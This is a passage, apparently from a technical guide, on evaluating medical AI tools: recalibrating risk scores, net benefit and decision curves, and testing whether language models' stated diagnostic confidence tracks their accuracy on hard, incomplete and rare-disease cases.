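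Shifting the intercept adds the same constant, here −0.86, to every patient's log odds, which multiplies the odds by 0.42. This adjustment requires the least data. With the 122 cases in the example, the interval for the 0.42 factor is 0.34 to 0.53. With 30 cases, it would be about 0.27 to 0.67.

If only the prevalence had changed, this shift would equal the correction for a new base rate described earlier, but often more has changed. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% did. Correcting for prevalence alone would have multiplied everyone's odds by about 1.7. But the model was already overestimating risk there, with an intercept of −1.04, so the predicted odds had to be cut to about a third. Because the slope was 0.63, a shift alone would not have been enough, and researchers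 re-estimated the weight of each predictor. This repair is more thorough than any in the table and needs a large sample.

Refitting the intercept and slope corrects the spread of the risks as well as their average. This requires patients at both low and high stated risks, because the slope depends on how outcomes differ between them. When the inputs are a network's raw scores, the method is called Platt scaling.

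Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a simpler version of Platt scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature setting of a language model works the same way. The chest X-ray model described earlier gave pneumonia a probability of 97.6%, from scores of 6, 2 and 1. With T = 2, the scores become 3, 1 and 0.5 and the probability falls to 82.1%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of cases with known diagnoses. The hospital can't use temperature scaling on a tool that displays only its top answer.

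Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but it did almost nothing for the tool in the table. With two labels, ill and well, temperature scaling moves all the risks towards 50% or all of them away from it, and leaves a risk of 50% unchanged. It can therefore correct general overconfidence but can't lower all the risks at once. The best T for this tool is 0.92, which makes the risks slightly more extreme and moves the top group further from the truth.

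Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function. It chooses the steps that best fit the outcomes without letting the risk fall as the tool's output rises. If 10 of 50 patients with an output of 40% were ill, but only 8 of 50 with an output of 45%, it would merge the two groups and give all 100 patients a risk of 18%. It can follow a rising curve of any shape, but it needs the most data because every step is a separate estimate. Its ECE in the table is 0 only because it copied the observed shares. All the figures in that column make the repairs look better than they are, because they come from the same patients the repairs were fitted to. A fair test needs new patients. Minderer and colleagues fitted T on 20% of their test images and measured calibration on the other 80%.

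For a tool that estimates the risk of one disease, the first three repairs leave the AUROC unchanged, because adding a constant to everyone's log odds, or multiplying or dividing them all by the same positive number, keeps the patients in the same order. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair of patients, but it can create ties, which may alter the AUROC slightly. With three or more labels, temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels for each patient but can occasionally change which of two patients has the higher risk of pneumonia.

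After Van Calster and colleagues refitted ADNEX's intercept and slope on the same 894 women, its ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017 and its AUROC remained 0.911, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold dropped from 79% to 69%. Refitting raised most women's estimated risks, so more of them crossed the threshold. About 13 more women with cancer and about 105 more without it would have had the extensive operation. Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a cancer and operating extensively on a woman without one, so the refitted model looks worse than the original by that measure.

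A repair that works at one hospital may do harm at another. Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used to fit a repair come from the same population as those the tool will be used on later. Minderer and colleagues cite earlier research in which methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data. Suppose a second hospital's patients resemble those the tool in the table was developed on, so the tool's original risks are correct there. If that hospital copies the first one's shift of −0.86, patients with a true risk of 30% will get a stated risk of 15%. Differences in referral or laboratory kits could make one hospital's repair wrong for another in this way. Each hospital has to fit its own repair and, because patients change over time, check it again later.

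### Net benefit

Whether miscalibration matters depends on the decision. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of 20% or more, it makes no difference whether a patient's stated risk is 50% or 80%, but it makes a great difference whether it is 18% or 30%. Net benefit measures the quality of the decisions at a given threshold:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

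The last term is the weight of a false positive. At a threshold of 20%, it is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the harm of treating four well patients unnecessarily equals the benefit of treating one ill patient. Clinicians and patients should choose the threshold on medical grounds. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed ADNEX with clinicians from several countries, the clinicians gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

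In the example, doctors using the tool as supplied would treat the 400 patients whose stated risk is 30% or 80%. Of these, 104 are ill and 296 are well, so the net benefit is 0.104 − 0.296 × 0.25 = 0.030. Treating no one gives 0, and treating everyone gives 0.122 − 0.878 × 0.25 = −0.098, so using the tool is better than either. Its net benefit equals that of finding 30 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

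If the hospital shifts the intercept, the middle group's predicted risk falls from 30% to 15%, and doctors treat only the top 100 patients, half of whom are ill. The net benefit rises to 0.050 − 0.050 × 0.25 = 0.0375. After the shift, 246 well patients avoid treatment and 54 ill patients miss it. Sparing four well patients counts as much as treating one ill patient, so sparing 246 is worth as much as treating 61.5. The net gain is equivalent to treating 7.5 more ill patients per 1,000. A doctor who finds it unacceptable to leave those 54 patients untreated wants a threshold below 20%.

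A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The table gives four points on the curve, and its last column shows the tool's net benefit after the intercept shift.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Tool as supplied | Tool after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| 30% | −0.254 | −0.023 | 0.029 |
| 40% | −0.463 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

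The miscalibration is harmless at treatment thresholds of 10% and 40%, because repairing it doesn't change which patients are treated. At 30%, the unrepaired tool is worse than no tool, because doctors treat 300 patients whose true risk is only 18%. The curve should cover only thresholds that some clinician would consider. Even tools that look excellent should be compared with treating everyone. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.443, but extensive surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.428, because nearly half of them had cancer.

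Errors that don't move anyone across the threshold don't affect net benefit. A doctor who tells a patient her risk is 80% when it is 50% may frighten her badly without changing her treatment. If patients will see the number, the calibration plot matters even when the decision curve looks good.

Neither one shows that patients will do better with the tool. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can stay well calibrated after deployment and still harm patients, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a tool gives 100 patients an 80% risk of dying within a year, based on past patients who rarely received a certain drug. With the drug, 50 of them would die within the year. If doctors withhold it because the predicted risk makes treatment seem pointless, 80 will die, so the tool will be perfectly calibrated for these patients.

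### What the guidelines ask for

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the overview by Van Calster and colleagues, lists four results as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the stated risks in patients with and without the disease. The ECE and the Brier score are optional.

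TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for prediction studies, recommends that researchers report calibration and explain how they chose their sample size. TRIPOD+AI, its 2024 update, covers models built with regression or machine learning. According to Riley and colleagues, the sample size explanation should give the prevalence, AUROC, O:E ratio, calibration slope and spread of risks that the researchers assumed, and the interval widths they were aiming for. Stating only that the study used all available patients doesn't provide this information.

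TRIPOD+AI covers what authors report, and a fully reported study can still be a bad one. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for assessing a prediction model's quality, risk of bias and applicability. A study with a low risk of bias can still have low applicability to a hospital whose patients differ from the study's.

Many tools will arrive without such evidence. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 3.7% of machine-learning papers mentioned testing on outside data. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so they probably missed some, and nearly all the papers they found came from the last five years. If a supplier has only an AUROC, the hospital can ask for each test patient's stated risk and outcome, with names removed. Those two columns are enough to calculate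 every measure in this section except subgroup results.

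## Testing whether a language model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

A risk score gives a probability for every patient, which an evaluator can compare directly with outcomes. A language model usually gives its diagnosis in prose, so the evaluator must first obtain a probability from it. This is normally the probability that the model's answer is right, rather than that the patient has a particular disease. The measures used for risk scores still work if the outcome is whether the answer was right instead of whether the patient was ill.

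### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a diagnosis and a percentage for how likely that diagnosis is to be correct. This takes one run, works with any product and gives a figure that a clinician can read. But the model writes the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the figure matches how often such answers have been right. The figure also depends on the wording of the prompt. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, had gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, choose between two diagnoses. Its stated confidence was about 3 points lower when the prompt labelled the options with names instead of letters.

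The second way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, which may be a word or part of one. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "C", the probability it gave to "C" can serve as its confidence. This also takes only one run, but the supplier has to make the probabilities available. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their suppliers did not provide these probabilities at the time.

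Token probabilities are harder to use when the answer is free text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity" (poisoning by a group of drugs that includes some antihistamines), which the model wrote in five tokens. The first token had a low probability, but the others were very likely once it was in place, so the average was 75%. Suppose the first token has a probability of 10% and each of the other four 92%. The average is 76%, although the model had a 90% chance of starting a different answer. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 7%, which better reflects that uncertainty, but the product shrinks with every extra token, so the model would look less certain about diseases with longer names.

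The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. If 14 of 20 runs give the same diagnosis, the agreement is 70%. This works with any product whose answers vary between runs, but it is slow. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one run of GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average and 20 runs took 29 minutes. Sending all the runs at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. When answers are free text, somebody also has to decide whether "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer.

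Agreement between a model's repeated answers can reveal only errors that vary from run to run. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only known symptom is a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. If flu appeared far more often in the model's training data, the model may answer "flu" every time. Agreement would then be 100%, even though a fever alone doesn't justify that certainty.

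### Two questions about the figure

However the model's confidence is obtained, an evaluator needs to check whether average confidence equals accuracy (calibration) and whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones (discrimination). The AUROC here is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions, made up of 655 from medical licensing examinations and two GPT-4 rephrasings of each. Each model had to divide 100% among the four possible answers. Qwen2-72B's average confidence (57.7%) nearly equalled its accuracy (57.8%). However, its average confidence was barely higher when it was right (58.6%) than when it was wrong (56.5%), so a doctor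 could not have used the figure to decide which answers to check.

The other models did little better on the second question. Omar and colleagues report a difference in confidence between right and wrong answers of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, though their table shows 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four of the 12 models were more confident when they were wrong, but this was statistically significant for only one. GPT-4o's difference of 5.4 points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60, if its confidence scores are normally distributed with the spread the study reports.

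On this test, GPT-3.5 was overconfident, with 49% accuracy and 82% average confidence, while GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% accuracy and 63% average confidence. Across models and specialties, less accurate models tended to be more confident. The 1,965 questions include two paraphrases of each original question. A model that misunderstands the original will often misunderstand the paraphrases too, so the test provides less information than 1,965 independent questions would.

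As with a risk score, a hospital can correct a language model's stated confidence if it is too high or too low, but not if it is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Which method works best

On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do. Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. Token probabilities had a higher AUROC in every model, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87 according to the study's summary, though its table lists one model at 0.70.

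GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. The best cutoff for its token probabilities placed 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones above the cutoff. A doctor who checked only the answers below it would read about 28% of all the answers and find 87% of the mistakes. With the best cutoff for stated confidence, the doctor would read about 38% and find 74%. Both results are somewhat optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same questions they used to measure these results.

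The probabilities were still too high, especially in small models. GPT-4o's calibration error was under 10 points with either stated confidence or token probabilities, but Phi-3-Mini's was over 40. Assigning 89% confidence to every GPT-4o answer would have given a Brier score of 0.10, the same as its stated confidence and only slightly worse than its token probabilities (0.09).

*Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence* extends the finding about stated confidence to 48 models, tested on 300 questions in the style of the US gastroenterology board examination. The three best-calibrated models, o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.2 and an AUROC of about 0.6. For all the models, stated confidence stayed high however difficult the question was.

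Han and colleagues tested more recent models on harder material. They used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society, each with a short history and usually three or four images, and ran each case 20 times. Users of the society's website, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median score of 59%. The researchers compared stated confidence, agreement between runs, and a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by their average stated confidence. For example, if 12 of 20 runs choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, its combined score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%.

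| Model | Right on first run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

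(Stated confidence is the figure from the first run.)

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its mistakes. Agreement identified them much better. For Claude, the simple percentage had the highest AUROC of the three measures. Han and colleagues favour the combined score because it was the only measure with a significant AUROC in all four models, but they devised it after collecting the data, and 94 cases are too few to choose between the methods. Gemini's AUROC could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.92 for the combined score and from 0.68 to 0.90 for agreement. The combined score's better calibration is also partly automatic, because multiplying by a number below 1 can only lower the score, which helps any overconfident model.

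Taking the most common of 10 answers raised Claude's accuracy from 49% to 55%, but did not significantly change the other models' accuracy. Gemini gave much the same answers each time, including the wrong ones. Results settled after about 10 runs per case, which halves the cost.

The advantage of token probabilities shrinks or disappears when the answers are open-ended. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on three sets of cases, after removing the answer options from the one set that had them. With Llama-3.1, a method based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on exam cases and 0.50 on dialogues with invented patients. On the dialogues, asking the model for a percentage did better than the best token method (0.67 compared with 0.59). Similarly, Gao and colleagues had earlier found that next-word probabilities stayed near one in three whatever was wrong with the patient. An evaluator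 therefore can't assume that a method chosen from exam results will work on the hospital's notes.

### Overconfident on hard cases, underconfident on easy ones

The studies so far suggest that language models are overconfident, but GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the test. Its average confidence was 11 points too low on Omar and colleagues' licensing questions. On the ultrasound cases, its stated confidence was off by 47 points and was mostly too high. The two tests differed in both prompts and difficulty.

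A preregistered 2026 study of 11 models found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect. A model can produce it simply by stating the same confidence for every case. Suppose a model always states 85% but is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. It is then underconfident by 10 points on the easy cases and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones. If three-quarters of the cases are easy, its overall accuracy is 85%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. A hospital that tested it on an ordinary week's patients would find nothing wrong, even though its confidence would be most misleading on the hard cases, where a doctor is most likely to want help.

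Calibration can also differ between medical specialties. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 examination questions from each of 20 specialties. The average calibration error was 0.041 in dermatology, where the models were most accurate, and 0.141 in social and preventive medicine, where they were least accurate and also overconfident. Part of the lower figure is noise, because on 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would have an average error of at least 0.024 by chance.

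Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration in that study. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model (90.4%) but only fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate (88.6%) and had the lowest calibration error (0.06). Some of these differences may come from how the models interpreted the prompt, which instructed them to rate the answer's "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain.

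Nazzal tried to find the conditions in which a single model goes wrong. He wrote 45 cases of cognitive decline that could be due to either an Alzheimer-type illness or depression. The evidence was strong, moderate or evenly balanced, and the details were clear, conflicting or incomplete. He gave each case to gpt-4.1-nano with three versions of the prompt. In the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.88).

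The exception was cases that mixed moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type illness with signs of depression. The model was right in four of these nine trials (44%), and its average confidence was 73%. The nine trials were only three cases with three prompts each, and even if all nine had been independent, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from 14% to 79%, which includes 73%. The result is a good reason to test more ambiguous cases, but it doesn't establish that the model is overconfident in this kind of case. The overall AUROC is also uncertain, since the model made only seven errors.

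Such a test can be uninformative when the model is strong. GPT-5.5 was right in all 108 trials with an average confidence of 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Its AUROC could not be calculated because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it wastes doctors' time if it leads them to check answers that are nearly always right.

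### When information is missing

Unlike examination questions, patients' first descriptions usually lack some of the information needed for a correct answer, so a model's stated confidence should start low and rise as it receives more facts. Ren and colleagues tested this with 583 cases, which they revealed in steps from 1% (one sentence or one exchange) to 100%. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of the case revealed. In the two sets of dialogues, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose with its accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.98.

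This result is limited evidence that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because the correlation is based on only six averages, one for each amount of information, and ignores the level of confidence. If accuracy rose steadily from 10% to 60% while confidence rose steadily from 90% to 95%, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The correlation also doesn't show how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4.1's AUROC, which measures this, was only 0.68 in one set of dialogues and 0.63 in the other.

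Missing and conflicting evidence may also affect a model's confidence differently. In Nazzal's cases, leaving out important details lowered gpt-4.1-nano's confidence by about 5 points, but adding conflicting evidence did not lower it significantly. When the evidence was evenly balanced between the two diagnoses, the model's average confidence ranged from 64% to 71%, although a sensible figure would have been near 50%. But in all 27 of those trials, it answered "yes" when asked whether it needed more information. That answer may be a better warning than the percentage, so an evaluator should ask for both.

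Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took two other approaches, using 500 examination questions and five models. First, they added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. The warnings hardly changed the models' accuracy. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time with every version of the prompt, and its confidence was slightly below its accuracy.

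Such warnings were misleading because the researchers had not removed any clinical facts, so it was reasonable for a model's confidence to stay steady. They instead interpret steady confidence as a failure to recognise lost information.

The second test replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models differed greatly in how often they chose it, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. Those confident wrong answers are a real fault, but a question can still contain enough information to point to a diagnosis missing from the list, in which case the appropriate answer would be "none of these". To test whether a model recognizes missing information, an evaluator should delete a decisive fact, such as the heart tracing of a patient with chest pain, and leave everything else unchanged.

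Doctors have the least information when they draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. In the PrIME-LLM study of 21 models, over 80% of the answers at this stage were not fully correct. This standard is strict, because a single omission can keep a list from being fully correct. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so doctors may get better answers from the same products with reasoning on.

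### Why confidence goes wrong

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests for models give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 marks on average by answering and nothing by declining to answer. If the test deducted one mark for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 marks on average, and answering would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. This explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains less well why they state 95% confidence in the answer, since those tests don't score stated confidence.

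Preference tuning may account for more of that. After a model's initial training, developers adjust it using people's judgements of which answers are better. If the judges prefer assured answers, the model learns to sound assured. Boie and colleagues suggest that such training can disturb a model's internal probabilities, and that differences between suppliers' methods may explain why models use the 0-to-100 scale so differently. They didn't test either idea. Omar and colleagues suggest that a model may also treat a topic as more certain because the topic appeared often in its training data.

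These explanations are compatible, and a hospital can't tell from the outside which apply to its product. It can only measure the result and see which remedies help.

### Remedies and their results

Changing the prompt has helped little so far. Bentegeac and colleagues told the models that they were medical experts, asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave them three worked examples. Token probabilities still predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did.

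Making the model check its diagnosis against the evidence looks more promising. In Ren and colleagues' method, MedConf, the model makes a diagnosis and retrieves passages about that disease from medical texts. From these it lists the expected symptoms and how important each one is. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and bases its confidence on the result. In one example, the model diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is only 30%.

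MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across six combinations of model and dataset. It beat the best of the 27 other methods each time, by 0.02 to 0.11. It takes several steps per answer, and so far only its developers have tested it, on two models. It may also give low confidence to a correct diagnosis when a patient's symptoms differ from the textbook description.

The way confidence is measured can also affect how long a consultation lasts. In simulated consultations, Ren and colleagues had a program question the patient until its confidence passed a set threshold. With average token probabilities, the consultation ended after about 5 utterances and the diagnosis was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, the consultation took 25 utterances and accuracy was 36%. With MedConf, accuracy was also 36%, but the consultation took 18 utterances. A different threshold would have changed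 all of these figures, so they don't show that one method is always more efficient.

A hospital can also recalibrate the model's stated confidence with the methods used for risk scores, for instance by fitting an intercept and slope to several hundred answers that doctors have marked right or wrong. If the original confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC close to 0.5), recalibration will give nearly every answer the same confidence, which at least shows staff that the figure is useless for choosing which answers to check.

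Developers can instead train the model to state better probabilities by scoring the percentage as well as the answer. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some type of case and is penalized using the Brier score. Stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, while stating 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. This is the lowest average penalty possible, so the training rewards accurate probabilities. Boie and colleagues cite an evaluation of biomedical language tasks in which calibration was poor at first but could improve with explicit calibration or further training. A model trained this way on examination questions could still be overconfident on a hospital's patients, so the hospital has to test it anyway.

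Using a larger model may also help. In Boie and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had a lower calibration error (0.063) than its two smaller versions (about 0.09). In Nazzal's comparison, however, gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than the smaller gpt-4.1-nano but worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Both models made very few errors, though.

### A test protocol

The test should use open-ended questions based on the hospital's own past cases. Public examination questions may have been in the model's training data. Han and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between older and newer quiz cases, but only 22 of their cases were new, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Each case should contain only what the doctor knew at the time of the decision. A discharge summary is unsuitable because its writer already knew the diagnosis.

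Before running the model, the evaluator should sort the cases by difficulty. One way is to have three doctors diagnose each case without seeing the outcome. Cases are easy if all three get them right, intermediate if one or two do, and hard if none do. Sorting by the model's own mistakes would be circular, since it would be overconfident on the "hard" cases by construction. A hospital with few hard cases can include extra ones if it reports each level separately and weights any overall figure by how common each level is in practice.

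Some cases should appear in three versions: one complete, one with a decisive fact deleted, and one with a contradictory finding added. The model's stated confidence should fall in the second and third versions, unless the remaining evidence still settles the diagnosis.

The evaluator then runs each case about 10 times in fresh conversations, with the settings that staff will use, including any reasoning before the answer. For each run, the evaluator should record the diagnosis, the stated percentage, whether the model needs more information, and token probabilities if the supplier provides them. If staff will see only prose, a few doctors should also read the answers and write down how certain each one sounds, because staff will judge the model's confidence from the wording.

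Two doctors who can't see the confidence figures should mark each diagnosis right or wrong and decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. For each level of difficulty, the evaluator reports average confidence minus accuracy, and the AUROC for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC calculated across all levels can look good just because the model is more confident on easy cases. Knowing that the model is less confident on hard cases is useful, but it doesn't help a doctor judge whether the answer to a particular hard case is wrong.

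Another useful measure is the unsafe confident error rate, which is what Tahermazandarani and colleagues call the share of all answers that are both wrong and at or above a chosen level of confidence. If 60 of 300 answers are wrong and 24 of those have a stated confidence of at least 90%, the rate is 8%. The evaluator should choose the level before seeing the results.

The precision of the AUROC depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08 with 270 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and about 0.15 with 101 right and 7 wrong. Running 300 cases 10 times each still gives only 300 independent cases, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole cases rather than individual runs.

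The hospital should repeat the test after every update and refit any repair to the stated confidence, because a new version can be more accurate but less well calibrated. Suppose the old version was right 75% of the time when it stated 90%, so the hospital displays 75%. If the new version is right 90% of the time when it states 90%, the old repair will understate its accuracy by 15 points. The evaluator should reuse the same cases, as in the monthly check for unannounced changes, to see also how confident the model was in each answer that changed from right to wrong. The evaluator should add a few dozen new cases each time, in case the old ones have reached the supplier's training data.

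## Testing rare and unfamiliar cases, and deciding when the tool should not answer

A few hundred past cases can show whether a language model's confidence tracks its accuracy, but hardly any of those patients will have a rare disease, so an evaluator has to seek out patients who do. Some cases are beyond what a tool can do, and in those it should abstain, which means withholding an answer and passing the case to a clinician.

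### What an overall score hides

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have a particular disease. A tool that misses all 10 but is right about everyone else is 99% accurate. A new version that finds all 10 but is wrong about 15 of the other 990 is 98.5% accurate. A hospital that chose by accuracy would keep the first version, even though it never finds the disease.

Sensitivity can also hide a tool's failure on a rare disease when one label covers several diseases. If a rare type of tumour makes up 2% of cancers, a cancer detector that misses all of them loses only about 2 percentage points of sensitivity. With 400 cancers in the test and a sensitivity of about 90%, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the loss would be too small to detect reliably.

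Testing more patients at random is a slow way to learn how well a tool handles a rare disease. Among 3,000 patients, about 6 will have a disease that affects 1 in 500. Even if the tool gets all 6 right, its long-run miss rate could be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If it gets 30 out of 30 right, the limit is about 10%. Fifty diseases that each affect 1 in 500 patients would together affect a tenth of all patients, if nobody had two of them. An evaluator can therefore test rare diseases as a group with far fewer patients, but the group's average may hide one disease that the tool always misses.

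### Building the test set

The set needs several kinds of case, and before running the tool, the evaluator has to decide what a good response to each would be. The examples in the table are for a tool that reads adults' chest X-rays and chooses from a list of diagnoses.

| Kind of case | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease on the tool's list | An uncommon lung tumour | The diagnosis, or abstention |
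| Common disease that looks unusual | Pneumonia in a patient with one lung | The diagnosis, or abstention |
| Disease not on the list | A rare inherited lung disease | "None of these", or abstention |
| Patient or image outside the tool's purpose | A child's chest, or an adult's knee | Abstention |
| Missing or unreadable input | A blank image | A message that the image is unusable |
| Ordinary case | Typical pneumonia, or a healthy chest | The diagnosis |

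Without the ordinary cases, a tool that always abstained would look nearly perfect.

Doctors can begin by listing the diseases that do the most harm when missed. They can then search several years of biopsy results, discharge codes and specialist clinic lists for patients who had them. Each case should again contain only what the doctor knew at the time. The ordinary cases should come from the same clinics and scanners as the rare ones, so that the tool can't identify the rare cases by the scanner used. Published case reports are convenient, but a language model's training data may include them.

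An evaluator can create a case with no correct answer listed by replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice case with "none of these". Other cases should include both "none of these" and the correct option, so that a tool can't score well by always choosing "none of these". A classifier with a fixed list of outputs can't choose "none of these", so the evaluator instead checks whether its highest probability falls low enough to trigger abstention.

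It also helps to mark the dangerous answers before testing, because accuracy counts all errors equally. Confusing two harmless cysts counts the same as calling a torn aorta a strained muscle, though only the second error is likely to kill someone. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses 200 radiology questions for which a radiologist labelled the answer options as high-risk, unsafe or contradictory. A second radiologist, who couldn't see those labels, then labelled every option again.

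### Common, medium and rare diseases

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with MoBayes, a system that reasons using Bayes' rule. In MoBayes, a language model only phrases the questions and turns the patient's replies into a list of findings. A separate program stores how often each finding occurs in each disease. After each reply, it updates the probability of every disease and chooses the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. If one disease's probability passes a set threshold, the program diagnoses that disease. Otherwise, it abstains.

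The test used 50 synthetic patients from a dataset covering 49 diseases, with another language model playing the patient. It compared MoBayes, which used the small GPT-5.4-nano for its conversations, with the full GPT-5.4 alone.

| Diseases | Patients | MoBayes right | GPT-5.4 right | MoBayes answered | GPT-5.4 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 90% | 55% | 100% | 75% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% | 94% | 82% |
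| Rare | 13 | 69% | 54% | 92% | 77% |

(The columns headed "right" count the top-ranked diagnosis for every patient, including those on whom the system abstained.)

Kesmen and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that GPT-5.4 degrades sharply on rare diseases while MoBayes stays nearly level. GPT-5.4 was right about 11 of the 20 common cases and 7 of the 13 rare ones, which is almost the same share, while MoBayes fell from 18 of 20 to 9 of 13. On the score they prefer, which combines accuracy on answered cases with the share answered, MoBayes fell from 95 to 83 and GPT-5.4 from 67 to 61. MoBayes did get two more rare cases right than GPT-5.4, but 13 cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since 7 right out of 13 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 25% to 81%.

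GPT-5.4 didn't abstain more often when the disease was rare. It answered 10 of the 13 rare cases and got 5 of those 10 right.

A second experiment supports their conclusion better. It covered 18 diseases, and the language models themselves supplied the symptom frequencies. GPT-5.4's combined score fell from 95 on common diseases to 75 on rare ones, while MoBayes's went from 83 to 84. But the researchers generated each patient's symptoms independently of one another, and MoBayes assumes this independence. In real patients, symptoms such as fever and chills tend to occur together, so the test probably favoured MoBayes.

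Kesmen and colleagues also ran MoBayes twice, once with the true disease frequencies and once with all 49 diseases treated as equally common. Ignoring the frequencies raised the number of correct diagnoses from 8 to 10 of 13 for rare diseases and lowered it from 13 to 11 of 17 for diseases of medium frequency. The total was 35 of 50 both times. A difference of two patients is weak evidence, but Bayes' rule predicts this trade-off. When the findings are ambiguous, base rates favour the more common disease, which is usually the right diagnosis but misses patients who have the rare one. Therefore, even a tool that uses base rates properly needs a safeguard for dangerous rare diseases, such as advising a further test when the disease's probability reaches 2% rather than 50%.

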